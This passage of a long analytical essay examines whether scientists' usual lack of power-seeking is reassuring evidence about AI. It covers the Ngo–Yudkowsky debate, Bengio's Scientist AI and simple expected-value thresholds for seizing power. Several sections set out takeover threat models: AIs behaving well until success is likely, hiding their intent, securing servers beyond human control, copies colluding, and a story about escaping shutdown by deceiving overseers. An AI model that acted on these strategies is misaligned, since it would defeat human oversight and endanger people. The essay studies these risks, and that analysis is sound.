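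The Aum chemists do not seem to have wanted to rule anything themselves, but they used their skills to serve a man who did. Premise 2 concerns scientists who seize power for themselves, so by that standard these chemists would be harmless. That is the wrong conclusion if the concern is catastrophe, because a researcher who will carry out any order is dangerous under a dangerous leader, even without personal ambition.

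Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, are a similar case. Each passed information about the bomb to the Soviet Union. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on nuclear weapons. Neither man gained much personal power, but both decided on their own judgement to alter the world's military balance, and deceived their employers to do it. By Karnofsky and Soares's test, their spying is closer to failure than anything Teller did, because any overseer at the time would have called it unintended and harmful.

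Los Alamos also offers evidence of restraint. The scientists there built the most powerful weapon yet made and handed it to the army. In July 1945, around 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first giving it a chance to surrender on public terms. When the petition had no effect, they did not try to sabotage the bomb or blackmail the government. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not going to build a bomb, and later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. But hardly any of these people could have taken the bomb for themselves, because soldiers guarded it and using it required aircraft and crews.

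Several famous scientists have turned down influence. Einstein declined the presidency of Israel in 1952, saying that he lacked the aptitude and experience to deal with people. Michael Faraday refused the presidency of the Royal Society. Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, refused both the Fields Medal and a million-dollar prize. These offers carried more honour than power, and the Israeli presidency is largely ceremonial, so the refusals are only modest evidence that these scientists did not want power. Einstein also cared about politics. In 1939 he signed the letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb.

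Other scientists have sought high office and won it. Angela Merkel had a doctorate in quantum chemistry and worked at a research institute in East Berlin until the Berlin Wall fell, then led Germany for 16 years. Margaret Thatcher was a research chemist before she became a lawyer and a politician. The mathematician Paul Painlevé was twice prime minister of France. All three took power lawfully and gave it up, but António de Oliveira Salazar, a professor of economics, ruled Portugal as a dictator from 1932 to 1968. Whether he counts as a scientist depends on the definition, but the UNESCO totals that make the number of harmless researchers look so large include social scientists.

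Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases, because there is no list of all the scientists who had comparable chances. But the cases do rule out the strongest reading of premise 2, since scientists with real opportunities have sometimes sought power, and have more often helped others use it or acted secretly on their own convictions. The premise is still defensible as the weaker claim that very few scientists try to take over a government. In nearly all the cases above, the scientist needed a state, a patron or a following to have any large effect.

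### People who want power tend to leave research

Merkel and Thatcher had stopped working as scientists by the time they governed. Scientists are a biased sample in general, because people who want power have good reasons to leave research. It is hard to run a country or a large company while working in a university laboratory. Those who stay have, to some degree, chosen research over power, which is part of the reason scientists seem uninterested in power.

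The Swedish tests suggest that this sorting starts early. When the men were 18 or 19, army psychologists rated the future academics about as high in leadership as future municipal councillors, but below future mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. A research career cannot have caused that gap. The ratings measure aptitude for leadership, not desire for it, and some of these men may have chosen universities because they were unlikely to succeed as leaders. Either way, research attracted a different group from the people who reached the top jobs.

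A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that 10% of people capable of research strongly want power, that this desire is unrelated to their ability, and that 80% of those who want power leave research, compared with 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 capable people, 100 want power and 20 of them stay. Of the other 900, 720 stay. The share of researchers who want power is then 20 out of 740, or 2.7%. An observer who looked only at working scientists would underestimate how common this desire is among capable people by a factor of almost four. The observer would underestimate it to some degree whenever people who want power leave research at a higher rate than others.

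This makes scientists a weaker base rate for AI. A developer who trains a system to do excellent research is selecting for research ability, and nothing in that process automatically removes ambitious systems the way politics draws ambitious people out of science. If a capable system had a drive towards power, it would stay in the laboratory. The fairer comparison is with everyone who is capable of research, including Merkel, Thatcher, Shockley and Khan, and that group looks less tame than the people who remain in research.

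Selection also helps the argument, because a filter can only separate people who already differ. Universities are full of very able people who, like Stern's biologists, could have earned more elsewhere and chose not to. If the ability to do research always brought a strong wish for power, all the capable people would want to leave, and those who stayed would be the ones who had failed to get out. So some people can do research without strongly wanting power, and the existence proof holds despite the objection.

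Scientific ability and ambition may be partly linked. Feist compared more and less creative scientists, all of whom had stayed in research, and found that the more creative ones were more dominant and ambitious. The comparison might understate the link if the most capable and driven people are also the most likely to get good offers outside science. The link is moderate, the two groups overlap a great deal, and the assertiveness involved is the kind that wins arguments and grants. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the ideal researcher is driven only by curiosity. Developers who want an AI with a scientist's ability and none of the ambition would be seeking a combination that is common among people but somewhat less common among the best scientists.

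## Whether research itself requires ambition and planning

Scientists who never want high office still have to plan. In 1972 Rainer Weiss, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked out how to build a detector for gravitational waves. He and his colleagues needed about twenty years to persuade the US government to pay for a full-sized one. The project ran into trouble and got a new director. Its first instruments detected nothing for years, so the team rebuilt them, and the first detection came in September 2015. Weiss pursued one goal for more than forty years and found a way around each obstacle, so he was clearly an agent.

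Careers like this one support the reply that scientists show how much limited agency can achieve, not that research can be done without agency. But although Weiss sought money and staff for a detector, he did not go on to seek control of the body that funded it. It is still unclear how much planning research takes, and whether planning for a narrow goal tends to lead to planning for wider ones.

### Whether scientific skill comes apart from the drive for power

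Ngo began his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky by distinguishing solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world. He thought people might build AI that understands the world much better than humans do but is much less agentic. He cited GPT-3, which could do a range of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He said he would have been much less optimistic if language models had needed training on complex tasks in simulated worlds before they could reason at all.

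Ngo had argued that evolution fitted human brains for gaining power far more than for science, but he suggested the two might separate. He thought that without the emotions and reward signals that evolution built into us to drive our pursuit of goals, we would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He also thought that mathematics depends on recognising patterns much more than running a company does. A chief executive needs long-term memory, motivation, awareness of their own thinking, and the ability to stay coherent over long periods.

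Yudkowsky thought that Ngo underestimated what the two abilities have in common, and he cited the history of human skill as evidence. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, never for proving theorems, yet the resulting brains could later do mathematics and build nuclear power plants. If skill could spread from handaxes to theorems, it might also spread from theorems to manipulating people. As in his comparison of red and blue cars, an AI might never need to manipulate people, but very little would prevent it from doing so.

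Ngo answered that there is an opposite bias, because people who do not know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind able to see could also hear.

Evidence from humans helps somewhat in deciding between these views. In the Swedish army tests, cognitive ability and aptitude for leadership varied separately, but the academics scored above the middle of the leadership scale. Nearly every scientist can bargain, flatter, keep a secret and guess what a rival will do. The gap that Ngo hopes for in AI is much larger than any gap between ordinary groups of people, and we cannot tell from human evidence whether it is achievable.

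Ngo later proposed a way to estimate how strongly training would push an AI towards understanding people. For an AI trained to design tiny machines, one would compare the extra reward from starting to model humans with the extra reward from getting better at designing the machines. If modelling humans added very little, training should not push the AI towards it. Yudkowsky objected that humans did not get nuclear power through any reward for building power stations. Ngo thought this happened only because human genes are limited in what they can pass on, which favours general learners. An AI's training does not have that limit.

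Ngo's reply seems reasonable, but GPT-3 is awkward evidence for him because it was also surprisingly general. Yudkowsky pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many fields, and that GPT-3 generalised more than even Yudkowsky had argued it should. So a system trained without the genetic constraint still picked up many abilities that nobody had specifically trained. But it lacked persistence in pursuing goals, and Yudkowsky suspected that this was why simply enlarging such models would not produce general intelligence.

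### Theorems, hypotheses and experiments

Mathematics is the most favourable case for Ngo, because a computer can check a formal proof and the theorem need not mention the physical world. Yudkowsky still thought that human mathematics was "very much about goals". To prove a theorem, a mathematician looks for smaller results that would make the proof easier, tries to prove them, and drops any that don't help. The smaller results are valuable only for what they lead to, so the mathematician is planning, even though the obstacles are logical and nobody has to be persuaded.

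Yudkowsky conceded, however, that it was plausibly much easier to build a system that was superhuman at formal proofs but not agentic, though he did not promise that the approach would work. In the shallow theorem-prover he had sketched, a separate search procedure would decide what to try next, as in the game-playing program AlphaZero. That procedure might be powerful without being able to reflect on itself. He said he would switch to this line of research at once if a proof alone could save the world.

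Yudkowsky also conceded that an AI at the level of a "village idiot", trained only in subjects like mathematics, could probably give people some useful outputs without destroying the world, provided Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about an AI at Einstein's level. He usually regards the difference in intelligence between the two as very small, but he called this one of the rare cases where it matters. The concession does little to support LeCun's argument, because LeCun's own example is Einstein.

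Yudkowsky then asked Ngo to predict why Yudkowsky thought solving scientific problems was harder to make safe than proving theorems. Ngo guessed that people have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor and added others. An AI scientist has to model the real world to come up with hypotheses about it. On many understandings of science, it also has to design experiments. This is consequentialist planning on a small scale, because the scientist searches for a set-up whose results will depend on which hypothesis is true and chooses it for those results.

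Ngo replied that modelling the world is a matter of degree. Some physics is almost the same as mathematics, and what a body sees and hears as it moves through the world is very different from a file of particle collider results. An AI might learn science mostly from such files and have little awareness of itself. Yudkowsky granted that an AI restricted to data it had no part in producing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". But he warned that training might still produce an active scientist if that were a simple way to solve the problems.

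Johannes Kepler did science of this restricted kind. He worked out the laws of planetary motion largely from Tycho Brahe's observations, without needing experiments. He did need the observations, though, and after Brahe died in 1601 he took them before the heirs could stop him, as he later admitted in a letter. Restricting a researcher to other people's data removes the need to plan experiments, but a researcher with goals may still scheme to get the data. An AI that is given the data in a file has less reason to do that, which is a point in Ngo's favour.

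Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether a system can have only a little planning ability. Ngo thought it could, and that the amount would depend on the training data. The science he had in mind requires much less influence on the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the underlying machinery that makes planning possible. In his analogy, people in the sixteenth century would find making one mRNA vaccine almost as hard as making a hundred million, because the difficulty lies in being able to make any at all.

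Ngo then suggested that a small amount might look like an AI that developers train to run scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It becomes very good at finding patterns in the results, but if they leave it running for a week or a month it forgets what it is doing, because nobody trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky accepted that limiting an AI's attention span was a sensible precaution, though not enough to make it safe. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL had trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or fragments of words, and then handled about 4,000.

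Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold stretch. A hundredfold one would have surprised him a little, but not Yudkowsky. If developers train an AI on projects that take eight hours, a tenfold stretch lets it work for 80 hours, or two working weeks, and a hundredfold stretch lets it work for 800 hours, or about five months of full-time work. An AI that loses track of its project after two weeks could help with many experiments but could not do what Weiss did. One that can keep going for five months is much closer to an independent scientist, which its developers might not have intended to build.

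How much planning research requires depends on the kind of research. A formal proof may need no plan that involves the outside world, analysing old data may need very little planning of that sort, and an experimental programme needs a lot. Barnett and Gillen's argument that only a planner can deal with unforeseen obstacles applies mostly to experimental programmes. Most transformative research is also experimental, so examples from pure mathematics offer only limited reassurance. Experiments on recent AI systems are needed to find out whether they have the persistence that GPT-3 lacked.

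### Wanting power and finding it useful

LeCun's examples of elephants and Einstein concern a drive to dominate, which is a wish for power for its own sake. A person can also want power as a means to something else. A biologist with no interest in giving orders may still want a larger laboratory because the experiments take twenty people to run.

One reply to LeCun, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats power as a means and calls any conflict between agents with different goals a "game of dominance". A goal here is a way of ranking possible future states of the world, and the agent that gets closest to its goal wins. An agent doesn't need an instinct to dominate to play. It only has to pursue a goal, predict the effects of its actions, and meet somebody whose goal conflicts with its own. In the comments, one reader compared this to the way people treat ants in their homes. People have no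 instinct to poison ants, and most get no pleasure from it, but they do it very effectively.

The post's author also thought that an AI might win most easily by hiding that it was playing. It would do what people expected, and they would gradually hand it decisions and resources because it was useful. LeCun's comparison with a non-dominating member of staff did not reassure the author, because dictators often start out in that position. This makes good conduct harder to interpret. An AI that only accepts what people offer is not even power-seeking in the sense used here, and observers might not learn anything about its goals until people tried to take the power back.

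The reply's weak point is its assumption that conflicts will be serious. Scientists often have conflicting goals over grants, posts and credit, and usually settle for less than they wanted. A compromise may leave one side worse off, as the post's author says, but losing a grant matters far less than losing control of the future. An AI with a modest goal might have as little reason as most scientists to refuse a compromise. LeCun's argument does not rule out that an AI without a drive to dominate could be dangerous. The post shows that this is possible, but not how often serious conflicts would arise.

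Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about the same distinction in humans. Ngo said people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles things they evolved to do. Yudkowsky denied that this was the only reason, and Ngo agreed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the debate, later suggested that differences between men and women might be relevant evidence. Yudkowsky replied that men might seek to take over the world for reasons unrelated to intelligence, but that sufficiently clever men and women would follow the same reasoning and try to do it too.

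If Yudkowsky is right, removing evolved drives would still leave the more intelligent reason for seeking power, which is that it helps achieve other goals. But his evidence was thin. He mentioned himself and a few people he knew, all of whom had devoted themselves to saving the world, and power is more useful for that than for ordinary ambitions. Most very clever people have smaller goals. The scientists in the previous section who sought influence did so partly to build a particular weapon, laboratory or career, which fits his view, but few of them needed to control a country to do so.

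### The mathematician who wants only the theorem

Andrew Wiles spent about seven years working in near-total secrecy on Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem that had been open for more than three centuries. He released older results a little at a time so that colleagues would think he was doing his usual research. He announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer found a gap, and he repaired it the next year with his former student Richard Taylor. Wiles is as good an example as any of ambition limited to one domain, yet even he misled colleagues, though harmlessly, for the sake of his theorem.

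The fact that he wanted only a theorem does not fully explain why his ambition stopped there, because even a purely mathematical goal can give someone reasons to want land and electricity. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky once suggested that an AI built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, another famous problem in mathematics, might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers.

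Part of the answer is that power would not have helped Wiles much. Suppose a researcher has *T* working years left and could spend *t* of them gaining money, staff or authority, after which the research would go *k* times as fast. Ignoring the risk of failure and every other value the researcher has, gaining resources first is worthwhile only if

*k* × (*T* − *t*) > *T*

If a scientist with 30 years left spends 10 of them gaining resources, their research must then go more than 1.5 times as fast to get more done overall, because only 20 years remain. For a mathematician who works with pencil and paper, it probably would not, because money can't duplicate the talent of someone like Andrew Wiles. A laboratory of fifteen people may do many times as much as one biologist, so a biologist may gain by building one. Biologists may therefore look more ambitious than mathematicians even if their motives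 are the same.

The same calculation gives a different result for an AI that can run faster, or in many copies, on more computers. If its problem would take 30 years on its present machines and it could get more machines in a month, they would have to speed up the research by only about 0.3% to make up for that month. Under these assumptions, an AI that wanted only to prove a theorem would nearly always have a reason to get more computers first. It would not necessarily steal them, since it could ask, but a limit that came from Wiles's circumstances would not protect people from such an AI.

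No real mathematician wants only to prove a theorem. When Andrew Wiles was working on Fermat's Last Theorem, he also had a family and colleagues, and presumably wanted sleep, friendship and to think well of himself. These other desires would have made most ruthless plans unattractive to him, even if they would have produced a proof sooner. An AI that wanted only to prove a theorem would have no other desires to restrain it, so it would be more dangerous than a human mathematician, even though its goal sounds more innocent.

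A second kind of limit is on ability. Beavers build dams well but cannot learn much else, and Yudkowsky considered whether an AI could design tiny machines in the same way. His answer was "Perhaps, but not by default". He noted that no animal has smelted iron to make better claws, although iron claws would be useful, which suggests that specialised abilities have a narrow range. He allowed that animals are an unreliable guide, since computers beat people at chess without general intelligence.

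Scientists' abilities are not as narrow as beavers'. Thatcher went from chemistry to running a country. Yudkowsky's example was von Neumann, who helped to develop the theory of utility functions, which represent an agent's preferences as numbers. Von Neumann also had views on politics, and in 1955 he joined the commission that ran the American nuclear weapons programme. Yudkowsky argued that von Neumann's great achievements did not come from a narrow specialist who thought only about mathematics and science. Perelman, who turned down his prizes, looks like a counterexample, so a single case proves little. But if the most capable people tend to be general thinkers, narrow ability is probably not what keeps scientists harmless.

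If neither circumstances nor narrow ability will limit an AI, engineers could try to limit it through training. Ngo thought that, with enough training, obedience would constrain an AI about as strongly as the survival instinct constrains humans. He admitted that people often act against that instinct, but called it a good starting point. Yudkowsky doubted that training would produce obedience. Evolution selected people strongly for leaving descendants, and they came to want things that used to go along with that, such as sex and sweet food. Similarly, training for obedience might produce an AI that wants something that went along with obedience during training.

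Ngo replied that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made them pursue it directly. An AI that has read about obedience does have a concept of it. This difference is real, but the AI could still understand obedience without caring about it, just as a criminal can understand the law and not care.

### Keeping the understanding and dropping the agency

Yoshua Bengio has proposed avoiding these difficulties by building an AI that understands the world but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Scientist AI. It is modelled on an idealised, selfless scientist rather than on real people, because people are agents who sometimes deceive others and protect themselves, and an AI that copied them might do the same with much greater abilities.

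Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency has three components, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to gain and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, so even a very intelligent person with locked-in syndrome has none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one state of the world over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A program that classifies pictures by the probability of each label does not, but it would acquire a preference if its designers gave double weight to mistakes about one kind of picture. Bengio and colleagues think removing one component should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would have no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

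The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data and weighs them against one another, and an inference machine uses the weighted theories to answer questions. If *L* is the length of a theory *T* in bits, its weight after seeing data *D* is

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ 2^(−*L*) × P(*D* | *T*)

so the system prefers theories that are short and that make the data probable. A theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The system answers a question by averaging over all the theories according to their weights. If two theories are equally good and only one of them predicts that a drug is poisonous, it should report a 50% chance of poisoning, where an ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and be confident in it.

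Bengio and colleagues also offer an answer to Yudkowsky's point about experiments. They treat research as a cycle in which the AI weighs theories and suggests experiments, and people carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. The more the AI expects an experiment to reduce its uncertainty, the more often it suggests that experiment. For example, suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment has a 90% chance of a positive result under one and a 10% chance under the other. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the experiment and 0.47 bits after it, whichever way the result goes, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. An experiment with the same chance of a positive result under both theories would not reduce the uncertainty.

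The system Bengio and colleagues propose lacks a good deal of what makes human scientists agents. It needs no career, budget or laboratory, and keeps no memory from one question to the next. But choosing experiments for what they are expected to reveal still involves searching for actions that produce a wanted result, even if that result is only information. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a system might try to tamper with its sources of information. They propose ruling out experiments that would do this, and having the AI reason about an imaginary world on which its own computations have no effect. These measures limit the scope of its planning, but somebody has to maintain them.

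They also acknowledge that a user could undo the design by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding back what happened. Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed a very similar case and disagreed about it. Ngo imagined an AI that describes the best plan for a hypothetical situation, and argued that it would reason about consequences without choosing its answers to bring anything about. Yudkowsky accepted that such an AI might be less dangerous if anybody could build it, but argued that it would become the dangerous kind as soon as somebody gave it the real situation as its hypothetical one, perhaps by adding a single line of code.

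Soares, who moderated that debate, thought that some of the danger lay in the plan itself. A plan that reliably makes its user rich, whatever competitors do, has to include ways of detecting and overcoming opposition, so it would be alarming no matter what produced it. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a similar objection. If someone asked the system how to cure cancer, its answer could include building an AI agent to do it. A reader might spot that step and refuse, but a subtler one would be harder to notice.

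Bengio and colleagues would respond with a guardrail, a second copy of the system that estimates the probability that an answer will cause harm and withholds the answer if the probability is too high. This would probably stop the obvious cases, but only if the second copy is at least as capable as whatever it checks, people decide in advance how much risk to accept, and users leave the guardrail switched on. Bengio and colleagues also accept that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

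Other critics doubt that the system would stay free of agency even if nobody misused it. Raymond D, commenting on the proposal, argued that a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever its model of the world failed to match reality. He thought this could happen without hidden goals or even inaccurate predictions. Bengio and colleagues also discuss how a prediction can affect its own outcome. If forecasting a bank failure would cause the failure, several different forecasts might all come true, and the system would in effect be choosing among them. They propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. Raymond D thought this would break down if copies of the system colluded.

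In the same LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, another participant defended the paper's general direction on the simpler grounds that an AI is more likely to become a dangerous agent if its training rewards outcomes in the world, and even more likely if those outcomes lie far in the future. This seems right, even if the system isn't completely free of agency. An AI trained only to explain a fixed set of data would have less practice than a human scientist at achieving goals, even if it turned out to have a few. But this argument only supports the claim that such an AI would be less risky, and Bengio and colleagues had hoped for more.

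Bengio has since softened his description of Scientist AI. When the podcast host Wiblin suggested that the idea was more consistent with agency than people had realised, Bengio agreed and said he could have explained it better. The title of his talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, leaves room for agency that people do control. This makes the proposal look more like an attempt to choose which parts of a scientist's agency to keep than like the opposite of a human scientist.

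The system would also leave people to choose the questions, raise the money, run the trials and deal with whatever went wrong, as Weiss and his colleagues did for their detector. People would therefore supply some of the agency that research requires, but they are slower than an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues expect companies and governments to compete to build increasingly autonomous AI, and a laboratory that lets an agent run the whole research cycle might well get results sooner than one that waits for people at every step.

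## Limited opportunity and limited lifespans

Scientists plan well but rarely plan to seize power, and the simplest explanation is that they would almost certainly fail. How far this explains their behavior depends on their chances of success and on what they stand to gain or lose.

### When seizing power pays

Suppose someone has to choose between carrying on as normal and trying to seize power. Let *Vd* be the value to them of carrying on, *Vw* the value of trying and winning, *Vf* the value of trying and failing, and *p* the chance of winning. On average an attempt is worth *p* × *Vw* + (1 − *p*) × *Vf*, which is more than *Vd* only if

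*p* > (*Vd* − *Vf*) / (*Vw* − *Vf*)

The units are arbitrary, so carrying on can be given a value of 1 and failure a value of 0. If this person thinks ruling would be ten times as good as ordinary life, *Vw* is 10, and an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above the threshold of 10%. No individual scientist's chance is close to that. At one in a billion, the illustrative figure used earlier, the attempt is worth 0.00000001, while a normal day in the laboratory is worth 1. This person therefore behaves just like a harmless scientist, despite badly wanting power and having no scruples.

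For someone who is already nearly satisfied, and for whom ruling would be worth only 1.05, the threshold rises to 0.95. Katja Grace, who found the idea of taking over the universe for romance laughable, is presumably in this position, as are most people who like their jobs.

The two people behave identically while *p* is tiny, but differently once it grows. At a 50% chance, an attempt is worth 5 to the first person and about 0.53 to the second, so the first tries and the second stays at work. At 99%, it is worth 1.04 even to the second person, who now has a slight reason to try. Contentment protects everyone else from a fairly powerful agent, but not from one that can win with almost no risk.

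The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses similar terms in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He calls the value of carrying on "non-rogue satisfaction", the appeal of winning "ambition" and the dislike of losing "failure aversion". He thinks people have too often argued that an AI would have some reason to seek power without asking whether that reason outweighs its reasons not to. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, had made a related point about convergent instrumental subgoals, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had called drives. An AI that might defeat humanity, but could not be confident of it, has less motive to fight when it could cooperate than an overwhelmingly powerful AI does, because it is less likely to win.

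The rule's largest omission is moral refusal. Carlsmith includes it as part of "inhibition", meaning how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do along the way. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name. By the rule alone, she should steal if success would improve her life by more than getting caught would worsen it. Many employees would refuse even on much better terms, because they would have to lie and steal.

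If *I* is the cost to the agent of doing such things, whether or not they work, the threshold becomes

(*Vd* + *I* − *Vf*) / (*Vw* − *Vf*)

In the first example, an inhibition of 2 raises the threshold from 10% to 30%, and an inhibition of 9 raises it to 100%, so the person would not act at any odds. The inhibition works like the penalty *c* for the coffee-fetching robot. A later section on values discusses where such an inhibition comes from and whether an AI would have one.

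The rule also assumes that the agent considers the option at all, and most scientists have presumably never considered a coup. The probability *p* is the agent's own estimate of its chance of winning, so a deluded agent may attack with no real prospect of success, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

The option to wait matters more for AI than for human scientists. Suppose the person in the first example expects a 50% chance of success in ten years and loses nothing by waiting. Carrying on as normal is then worth about 5 to them, because they can still make the later attempt, and the threshold for trying today rises from 10% to 50%. An agent whose power is growing therefore has a good reason to behave well for now, so its good behaviour is not evidence that it is content. Ordinary scientists seldom face this choice, because their chances of ruling a country don't improve with age.

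### What changes when the researcher is software

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers the case of an AI no cleverer than people. He asks whether AI systems could overthrow humanity and sets aside why they would want to.

Karnofsky's answer relies on copying. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running it. He takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. The calculations used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The same computing power could instead run about 300 million copies for a year.

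That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, about 6% of the world's working-age population, and more than thirty times the roughly 9 million researchers in the UNESCO figures. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, since the copies could earn money to rent more computers and could research ways to run more copies on each one.

The estimated number of copies depends on how much computing power training takes compared with running each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power to run, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, though he says that using her central assumptions throughout would have produced a larger population. Even 30 million skilled workers would be a large force, so the estimate could be ten times too high without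 changing the argument.

Copying an AI raises *p*, because an attempt by millions has a better chance than an attempt by one. It also changes how many would be willing to seize power. In the earlier calculation, 1% of scientists would do so if they could, or 90,000 people scattered among millions who would not join them and might report them. Copies of a single model start with the same dispositions, so probably either very few or nearly all of them would be willing. Their developers would have less reason to worry about a few bad individuals and more reason to worry about a training mistake that every copy shares.

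A copy may also lose less by failing. A scientist who goes to prison loses a career, a family and whatever the plot was meant to achieve. If a copy wants some outcome in the world and other copies want the same one, it loses very little by being shut down, because the others carry on. If *Vf* is 0.99 for such a copy, with *Vd* still 1 and *Vw* still 10, its threshold falls from 10% to about 0.1%. This applies only if the copies share a goal that is not about themselves.

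Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about speed, and its dangerous researchers are human. The average IQ is 140 on our scale, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars start to brighten and dim, one star per second, in a pattern that is synchronized only when viewed from near Earth. The changes stop after about a month and a half, having transmitted some four million bits, and then nothing happens for ten years.

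Humanity's scientists spend the decade studying the data. They work out that it is a picture of a world with different physics, and when a second picture arrives they begin to infer how objects move there. Thousands of years later they see creatures with tentacles trying to teach them the word "rock". They conclude that they live in a simulation, that its makers are not very bright, and that they should pretend to be stupid as well.

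The humans study the aliens' psychology and talk their way onto the aliens' internet. Then they break into its computers, solve the alien equivalent of protein folding, and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive by post. The mixture builds tiny machines that the humans control. From the first conversation, all this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, who therefore think about 60 billion times as fast.

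Yudkowsky's stated moral is that a good enough mind could learn a great deal from very little data, and that even Einstein was far from the limit. But the story also reverses LeCun's argument. Its characters are scientists like ours, only cleverer on average, and nobody has given them a drive to dominate. They want to avoid being switched off, and they have a large advantage over those who could do it. A reader can easily imagine decent people going along with the plan.

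Yudkowsky's story cannot show that the plan would work, because he decides that the vials do what the humans expect and that no alien looks at the computer logs. The humans' speed advantage in the story is also extreme. An AI that thinks fifty times as fast as a person would do a year's thinking in about a week. That would be a large advantage in any contest of wits, but it would not make cells grow faster or factories build sooner. Even the humans in the story have to wait a million years, with most of them frozen by the end, before the aliens tell them how to reply.

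### Whether the copies would cooperate

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both assume coordination. Karnofsky explicitly asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that work together against them, and he suggests in a footnote that the systems could simply email one another. To keep his plan going for hundreds of millions of years, Yudkowsky leaves the Earth to nine geniuses at a time, clones who work well together and are supervised by computer safeguards. But ordinary human scientists could hardly keep a secret plan on course for a decade.

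Karnofsky also uses coordination to answer two common objections. He argues that a balance of power, with many companies and governments each having their own AI, does not help if the systems side with one another, because what counts then is the strength of all the AIs against that of all the people. He thinks pulling the plug might also fail, because a large population of AIs could secure computers beyond human reach, for example by recruiting people to rent servers for them or by taking over a company's machines while appearing to do the company's work. He expects the systems to behave well until they see a real chance of success, just as a discontented population mostly avoids hopeless attacks on its government.

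Both replies depend on coordination among AIs. Without it, one company's AI could help catch another's, and a few servers of misbehaving copies would be easy to switch off. Incidents in 2026 in which many AI agents acted together without permission have made such coordination less hypothetical, but they do not show how long it would last or whether it would extend to systems from rival companies.

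In AI Impacts, Grace compares a stone age genius with an average modern American. The comparison is also an objection to Karnofsky, because it implies that power comes mostly from society. She notes that human-level intelligence by itself produced little more than "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". An AI as clever as a person would need society's accumulated knowledge, some of which is in habits and factories rather than on the internet. She also notes that elephants do not rule gnats, and that people have a reason not to hand important work to AI systems whose values they cannot check.

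She adds that people will have AI tools too. An AI agent that makes art would have been far ahead of a human artist in 2015, but hardly ahead of one using the image generators of late 2022. If people can always use tools nearly as good as the most capable agents, the agents will have only a small advantage and will gain power slowly enough for people to respond.

These are good reasons to doubt that one clever AI could take over the world, but they are weaker against Karnofsky, whose argument also depends on numbers and cooperation. If the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people, 300 million copies could staff three thousand such projects, at least for the work that isn't physical. Grace accepts that a group of AI systems might together outdo many people, and her best guess is that AI will be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating. In that case, the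 fact that human power depends on cooperation is a reason to worry about AI.

Her better reply to Karnofsky is that the total amount of AI labour matters less than the share that goes towards a takeover. Most copies will be writing software or answering customers. Suppose one hour in ten thousand goes into a plot without anyone noticing. With 300 million copies, that is the work of 30,000 people, about a third of the Manhattan Project's workforce, though the plotters would have to work in secret and without factories. The plot could be anything from negligible to enormous depending on the share, which nobody has measured because systems of this kind do not yet exist in such numbers.

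Copies might not share aims either. An AI that wanted its own reward or survival would compete with its copies, because each would put itself first, while an AI that wanted a disease cured would have millions of copies with the same goal. Copies' aims might also diverge as they learn different things in different jobs.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers a program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work, which is the closest thing to a scientist who can be copied. He expects copies to diverge, but argues that evolutionary pressures would then favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. This could take time, so copies might be divided at first and more united later. Shulman thinks such groups could override human values, but also that their discipline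 could help to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation.

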